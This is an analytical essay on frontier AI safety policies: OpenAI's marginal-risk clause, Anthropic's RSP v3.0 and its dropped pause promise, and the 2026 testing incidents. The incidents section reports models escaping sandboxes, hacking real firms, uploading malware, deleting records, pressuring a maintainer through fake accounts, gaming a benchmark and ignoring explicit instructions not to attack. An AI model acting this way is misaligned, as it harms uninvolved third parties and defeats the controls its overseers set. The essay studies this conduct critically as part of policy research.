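|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 30 | 1% | 26.0% |
| 69 | 1% | 50.0% |

This is the simplest form of the moving baseline, and nobody ever has to justify the total risk. Retiring old models doesn't remove the problem, because each already posed a 1% risk while people were using it. The problem is worse with open-weight models because copies stay in circulation.

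The total would be lower if the models shared weaknesses, and would stay at 1% if all ten failed in exactly the same circumstances. But a developer would need evidence of that overlap before relying on it, and a new model usually has new abilities, which can fail in new ways.

A cumulative limit would stop the drift. If a regulator allowed a total risk of 5%, counted from a fixed date, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would not, because it would bring the total to 5.9%. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends thresholds of roughly this kind, such as a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that could not have happened without AI. Ten independent models at that limit would together carry a risk of only about 0.1%. But nobody can yet measure risks so small, and developers would have to agree on how to share the allowance.

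A policy of staying safer than the worst released model lets the least careful developer decide how much risk everyone else may take, though it doesn't let risk creep up by small steps. Suppose four developers have models with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth releases one with a 20% chance. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 23.2%. The other four then relax their safeguards until each model carries a 15% risk. Each can still prove that its model is safer than the fifth, but the chance of at least one catastrophe has risen to 58.2%.

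If instead the danger is misuse and attackers can freely choose among the models, they will use the least safe one, so the total risk is 20% both before and after the other developers relax their policies. The rule is therefore almost harmless in this case but disastrous in the other, and a developer has to know which case it is in.

OpenAI's other condition, that loosening must not meaningfully increase overall risk, would block this outcome if the company applied it honestly. The first developer to relax would raise the total risk from 23.2% to 34%, which is clearly a meaningful increase. The condition is weaker against a series of small changes. OpenAI didn't set a baseline date for measuring overall risk or say how large an increase counts as meaningful, so it could approve increases of one percentage point at a time.

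### The case for counting other models

Critics of OpenAI's clause, including Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, complained in 2025 of a race to the bottom. Competitors can learn from a published exception that their own recklessness may lead others to relax their safeguards. This matters in a close race because a developer considering a shortcut no longer has to fear that careful rivals will keep better safeguards and win over customers who value them. OpenAI evidently recognised the danger, since it gave avoiding a race to the bottom as its reason for staying more protective than its rival.

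Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update and defining risks more clearly, while others were concerned. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The new version removed that category and based release decisions on whether safeguards had reduced the danger enough. That change gave OpenAI more discretion even if no competitor ever triggered the clause.

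The best reply to Tegmark is that a company can't prevent harm that will happen whatever it decides. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, another company may prevent very little by refusing the same requests, and its refusals can obstruct legitimate researchers. A policy that ignored the rival's model would overstate how much harm the company's refusals prevent. Kapoor and colleagues wanted a comparison for the same reason.

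The reply is correct about a single decision made after the rival has acted, but rivals can read a policy before they act. A company that promises to keep its safeguards whatever others do may sometimes put itself at a disadvantage for no immediate benefit, but the promise gives competitors less reason to expect it to follow if they cut corners. A developer that expects its products to displace a rival's cannot easily claim that its safety rules have no influence.

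There is also a practical argument for having such a clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the section on marginal risk, even though its author doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival. A company with no legitimate exception might quietly reinterpret its rules under pressure. An exception that requires a public announcement could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The author distrusts OpenAI partly because its earlier framework promised independent audits of its risk assessments and, according to the post, the company ignored the promise.

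Other industries allow some comparison between risks but give companies less control over it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. A developer using that principle would have to show that it had reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much as its looser safeguards increased it. A rival's bad behaviour would not count as a reduction. Ziosi and colleagues add that in American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A competitor's poor maintenance therefore does not allow an airline to relax its own.

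## Anthropic's 2026 decision to stop promising a unilateral pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published that day, it promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its serious competitors can show that they are careful. Anthropic changed the policy without ever having formally invoked an exception for less careful rivals.

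### What Anthropic promised before

The earlier versions used if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of protections in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

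Anthropic managed this for ASL-3, which is mainly about stopping people with modest expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It put those protections in place in May 2025. It had left the higher levels mostly undefined, and says it hoped that by the time they were needed, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could build alone. Governments moved slowly, and the company came to think that some of the protections might be impossible without government help. Its example is security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible" in a report. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

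Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the decision with a form of the comparative argument. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do their safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

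As the worked example showed, having careless rivals isn't enough to make a pause harmful. A pause makes the world less safe only if the company would otherwise have displaced a careless rival to some extent, or if its research and influence would have made other companies safer. Anthropic's policy mentions the research, and the phrase "set the pace" hints at displacement, but the policy gives no evidence that displacement would happen.

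### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets out the two side by side for each of four dangerous capabilities.

| What models can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it thinks every developer should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
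| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security against theft |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training and testing of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | Models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
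| Automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, assess alignment systematically and publish the findings | State-backed users and company insiders get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and models are unlikely to cause one on their own |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard for basic weapons and for sabotage. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. Because that standard is relative to other companies, Anthropic could meet it and still fall well short of the absolute standard in the last column.

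Anthropic publishes its own plans in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades itself on the goals there, but it calls them goals rather than hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because the company failed to reach it. One early goal was to launch unconventional research projects on security. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched them, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

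### When Anthropic may argue from its rivals' risk

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of threat, it must estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its model adds little to what other companies' models already do. This protects against the moving baseline, because a competitor's reckless release cannot reduce the risk Anthropic states for Claude.

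The competitor's release can still affect what Anthropic decides to do about that risk. The policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high absolute risk, and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must add four things to the Risk Report:

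- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models in use or making them more capable, including for safety research and policy
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

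These requirements cover some of the argument's premises better than others. The comparison with competitors addresses whether the rival's model is more dangerous, and the account of Anthropic's advocacy addresses whether it tried a third option. But Anthropic does not have to show that its deployment would displace a rival's, or that it would not make the rival more reckless. The word "unavoidably" implies that Anthropic's conduct has no effect on its rivals' risk, which critics who worry about races dispute. Version 3.0 also sets no ceiling on the risk Anthropic may accept. It lacks even the requirement in OpenAI's clause that the company's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

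The approval step puts the decision before people who do not run the company day to day. How useful that is depends on how independent they are and what they know about AI. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

### Three promises that depend on competitors

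Earlier competitor clauses let a company relax when a rival took more risk. An appendix to version 3.0 describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour would require Anthropic to do more.

The strongest promise applies when Anthropic has a lead. If Anthropic has built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to what a careful leader facing a reckless rival should do in the race model, which is to spend the whole lead on precautions.

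Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make that argument and it cannot yet match them. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but might not delay anything in the meantime.

Nothing here requires Anthropic to delay when the race is close and even one serious competitor is careless. The same is true if one competitor is secretive, because Anthropic would not have strong evidence about every competitor. Yet the comparative argument is about a close race with a careless competitor, which is also where the old promise would have had the greatest downside. Anthropic admits that it will often not know whether any of the three situations applies.

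### Karnofsky's case against the old promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, gives its fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite the next month. Unlike many people who accept the change, he does not regret it. He thinks unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea and that the old policy had begun to do harm.

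His central concept is the "grey zone", a period in which a developer can no longer make a good case that its model is safe but also cannot show that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its models would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish.

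The original plan assumed that reaching a threshold would alarm people. A company would stop, publish its evidence, and use it to press for rules that would bind everyone. In the grey zone there is no evidence like that to publish. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing there would look deluded, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He adds that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone stop, so a company that falls behind may lose influence over whether others do.

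Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed protection against state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. So everyone involved knew that an unwelcome finding could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were not capable enough, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to one.

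This point is serious and uncomfortable for Anthropic because it means the company's assessments were least reliable where they mattered most. But removing the consequence was not necessarily the best remedy. Any rule with serious consequences gives people a reason to distort the measurements that trigger it, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the measuring. Anthropic could have kept its promise and let outsiders make the assessment. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental, that suitable reviewers without ties to the company are hard to find, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage. Version 3.0 therefore requires outside review only for highly capable models, and only when the public report leaves out important information.

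Karnofsky also complains that impossible goals don't motivate people. Making Claude resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) was hard but achievable, and he believes Anthropic would not have got as far without the policy. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and a public commitment gave them a shared reason to do so. The higher security goals didn't motivate staff in the same way, and staff could gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope not to need the rest. Similarly, he says he runs five kilometres faster when he tries for a personal record than he would if he tried for a world record.

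The grey zone also weakens the procedure that replaced the promise. Anthropic has to make its four extra disclosures only if it determines that the risk from the industry is *high*. By Karnofsky's own account, it may be unable to determine that for a long time. During that time it could keep deploying models it cannot show to be safe, without having to explain how its competitors affected the decision.

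### Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma

Karnofsky doesn't think the race to powerful AI is a coordination problem or fits the model of a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic "as an opportunity rather than a warning", though he declines to name them. Carlsmith's answer to the prisoner's dilemma objection also relies on the belief that some competitors would not respond to restraint.

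If they are right, promising to pause in the hope that rivals will follow is a mistake. But pausing alone is also the worse choice in an ordinary one-off prisoner's dilemma, so the old promise would look doubtful either way. The dispute matters more for a *conditional* promise, under which Anthropic would stop if the others did. Such an offer could work with rivals who would like everyone to stop but fear being the only one. It achieves nothing with a rival who prefers racing to a general pause, but it also does little harm, because Anthropic would never have to carry it out. Making the offer would even help Anthropic learn which kind of rival it has.

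The appendix commits Anthropic to match competitors who can demonstrate that their models are safe, but not to join a pause by competitors who cannot. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, says he would not want the company to press on with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like an alternative, but this is his own view and the policy does not require it. He describes the appendix as a way of signalling intentions, with little downside and little benefit, and warns that Anthropic usually cannot see its competitors' safeguards well enough to promise more.

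Some of Anthropic's later statements suggest that the new approach makes coordination harder. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 filing as saying that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of its plan for slowing frontier development has to apply across the industry. If every company takes that position, none will begin a slowdown, even if all of them favour one. A month later, however, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own.

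Whatever kind of game the companies are playing, the reason Anthropic gave in February could apply indefinitely. Some developer will nearly always have weaker protections, and the policy names no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic would stop anyway. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances and has written a private document describing them. He doesn't want to make the document a commitment, because the right moment would depend on politics and on who found the evidence persuasive. Publishing it would still give outsiders something to hold the company to, and one of his sharpest critics asked him to do so.

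### Whether Anthropic broke its word

That critic, LessWrong's Oliver Habryka, wrote in the discussion under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking them about many people's impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. By his account, they answered that this had never been a promise but the RSP was, and that he should hold Anthropic to the RSP. He considers version 3.0 a meaningful breach.

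Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the text always mentioned that competitors might not follow similar rules. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He had recommended escape clauses for this situation in an earlier paper, and Habryka agreed that Karnofsky himself had been clear and reasonable throughout.

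Habryka objected to what other employees had said. He cited an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had maintained that the company had said when it would pause. Hubinger answered that he had been describing the policy at the time, which was very clear. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely, so it made sense to try something else. Habryka thought this missed the point, because a website that promised never to share its users' private messages, then changed its privacy policy and shared them, could also say that it had described the old policy accurately.

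GovAI's account of the early versions states plainly that Anthropic committed to pause, which supports Habryka's reading of the text over Karnofsky's description of the commitments as "implied". But the policy also stated that Anthropic could revise it, and Anthropic did so openly, giving reasons, before the higher thresholds forced it to act. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have taught other companies that they could scrap a safety policy as soon as it became inconvenient. The fairest conclusion is probably that Anthropic followed its rules for changing the policy, but that some of its staff had led people to rely on the policy not changing.

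That reliance also caused problems. Habryka says he told Anthropic staff for years that no company could secure its models against state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and that they dismissed his warnings. Meanwhile, he says, people made decisions assuming that Anthropic could. Some told him that America had to build powerful AI before China. When he objected that China would steal it, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. A less ambitious promise might have led them to a different strategy.

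Much of the AI safety movement's effort since 2023 has gone into testing models for dangerous capabilities, in the hope that companies and governments would commit to act on the results. Habryka thinks version 3.0 shows that this hope has failed and that people should campaign for direct limits on AI development. He underrates the testing, which still informs the Risk Reports, but he is right that a test has much less effect when no one has promised to act on the result.

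### Later versions and the first Risk Reports

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 added that the company remained free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the appendix says that Anthropic "would strongly consider" such a pause to make its models safer, which commits it to considering a pause but not to pausing. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and requires the trust to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 weakened Anthropic's promise to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance. The company now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and to give the rest a lightly redacted version.

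Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and neither appears to have relied on marginal risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the second report's ratings. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its estimate for known types of chemical and biological weapon, though not above "low", after discovering that a safeguard had had a gap for eleven months. The risk from automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had outgrown the best tests. Since Anthropic rated its risks as low in absolute terms, it had little need to compare them with other companies' risks, and nobody has yet seen the marginal-risk procedure in use.

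The reports revealed things that Anthropic could have kept quiet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was wrong to be sceptical of the idea at first. He found some of the August disclosures alarming but was mildly reassured overall, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

Outside reviewers found the reasoning less solid than the ratings suggest. Anthropic argued in its February report that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version along the lines discussed in an updated review. Without an outside reviewer, Anthropic might well have left the original argument unchanged.

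The terms of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. In reviews that the policy requires, Anthropic has promised that reviewers may publish anything except confidential information.

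### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The policy's most demanding threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic found this hard to apply and redefined the threshold in April and again in July. Since July, either of two conditions has been enough to meet it. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the fastest sustained pace it reached before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly account for much of that doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

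In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, and because the gains multiply, that year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which saw both versions, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

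METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read the public results and the policy and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR had newer evidence by then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

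On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's stock-market filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. In the November version, Anthropic bases its claim to have met the threshold on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. On 9 November, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has seen.

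The old policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, one of those that Karnofsky says would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's plans for automated research, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. The February rewrite therefore made a practical difference within nine months.

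These events also offer a first check on Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once a finding no longer triggered a pause. The November announcement supports the prediction, because Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that it had met its most serious threshold, when it could have waited for firmer data. The August report counts against it, because the public version still sounded more reassuring than the private one even though Anthropic no longer had a pause to avoid. A company preparing to sell shares has other reasons both to sound reassuring and to disclose a risk once its lawyers consider it material.

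Outsiders cannot settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The fear is reasonable, and redacting the evidence may well be right. But concern about less careful rivals now limits what the public can learn about Anthropic's risk, as well as affecting how much risk Anthropic will accept.

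Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If it covers a model that Anthropic considers highly capable, and leaves out as much as METR's assessment had to, the policy will require a full outside review for the first time. The promise to delay when clearly in the lead would also apply if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

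## The 2026 security incidents and whether the careful developer's models were safer

The comparative argument's second premise is that the rival's model is more dangerous than the careful developer's. For years, people judged this mostly by reputation. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. The investigations produced much better evidence for comparing the models, but it does not clearly show that the careful developer's were safer.

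### What happened

The incidents occurred during tests of hacking ability, in which a model usually has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. To find out the most a model can do, developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

OpenAI's incident came to light first. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that they were trying to cheat on a benchmark. Fox Business' *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test* reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI announced it the following week, on 21 July. OpenAI concluded that the models had been trying to complete their evaluation and that the research model was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI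 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's investigation also found evidence that its training may have reinforced the behaviour.

That announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model had broken into a stranger's system, but stopped when it recognised that a target was real. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Anthropic had told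 the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous.

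Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a similar configuration error. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* reported that The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, had identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta promised to give a full account later, but Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called its first statement brief and vague. Google did not confirm until September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

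Britain's AISI also had an incident in July, after deliberately giving models internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

### Why counting incidents cannot rank developers

By August Anthropic had found four incidents and Meta had confirmed one, but this does not show that Meta's models were safer, because a developer can report only the incidents it finds. A company that finds two of its ten incidents will look safer than one that finds all four of its own. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because its first search had missed a batch of transcripts. Ranking companies by such totals also gives them a reason to search less.

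The totals also depend heavily on how much opportunity the models had to cause incidents. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In the AISI tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is nearly 5,000 times the first rate, though the same developer made the models. The larger set covered many kinds of run and several models, whereas AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

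The developers' test environments were not independent of one another. Willison notes that a single contractor, Irregular, ran the Google test and was involved in incidents at the other three companies. OpenAI describes an incident in which the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, much as it did for Opus 4.7. The totals therefore partly reflect how often each company used Irregular and how often the exercises were set up badly.

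The incidents also differed in seriousness. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that configuration errors gave Anthropic's and Meta's models access to the internet, while OpenAI's model found its own way out through an unknown flaw. That makes OpenAI's case a worse failure of containment. But Mythos 5's conduct once outside may have been just as bad, and simply counting incidents gives both cases the same weight as one in which a model made a single mistaken connection and stopped.

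Inferring much from a single good outcome is also risky. In a July statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic pointed out that only the newest of the models involved had recognised a real target and stopped without prompting, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the same model stopped only about 5% of the time.

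### The same tests on several developers' models

A fair comparison has to put the models in the same situations, and the AISI incident came close to doing that by accident. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, leaving one among the other 79, and it involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up with an experiment for AISI, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed several times at a hacking exercise and could make progress by attacking an uninvolved outsider. They ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through these scenarios with the models' hacking safeguards off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious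 code to the outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
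| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic made both the worst model in the table and one of the two best. The differences between one company's models are larger than any consistent difference between the companies, so the premise that the careful developer's model is safer has to be checked for each pair of models. Comparing Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the careful developer's model was far more dangerous, while comparing Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra suggests the opposite.

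The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mainly because of obstacles that a more capable model might overcome. Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in these replays, even though it said when asked directly that this would cause real harm. So did five of the other six models in that experiment, while the sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 replays even after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack.

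The size of the differences depends on who designs the test. Anthropic ran its own version of the scenario on Claude models and recorded severely harmful actions in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3%. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, and the AI system conducting its test tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests among the Claude models they shared, but only AISI's test found the behaviour to be rare in the newer models. Anthropic also simulated the attack on Hugging Face and found that no released Claude model it tested carried it out. It didn't run that simulation on OpenAI's models, so the result is no evidence that Claude is safer than they are.

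An earlier set of tests also didn't show that the careful developer's models were safer. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which made them less likely to invent answers but also less useful.

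All these comparisons are between Anthropic and OpenAI, which both publish safety policies and allow outside testing, so they leave out most of the rivals that people worry about. The comparative argument is usually about a developer that does neither. Its models might do much worse, but these comparisons can't establish that.

### Careful companies and safe models

Independent ratings of safety practices slightly favour Anthropic, but by these measures even the top companies are careful only compared with the rest. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The same month, Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria for good risk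 management. The scores ran from 8% to 35%.

Such ratings assess what a company promises, publishes and checks, not how its models behave. The two can differ widely, as they did with Mythos 5. Anthropic audits every model before release, but its audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

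Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks designed to teach it to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Anthropic left those tasks out of the second version's training, partly because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

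This was an ordinary product decision, made on poor evidence by people who take alignment seriously. It is also what one would expect if the race objection is right, since users compare products on usability and cannot see alignment. Anthropic says it will not accept such compromises in more powerful models.

Being careful did help after the release. Anthropic searched for incidents that no victim had reported, corrected its own diagnosis in public, published the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR wide access to investigate. Its later models behaved better in both sets of tests. If that improvement is real, careful developers may make safer models on average over several releases, even when a particular release is worse. But the comparative argument is about whether to deploy one particular model, and a developer has to decide that before it can learn from the model's release.

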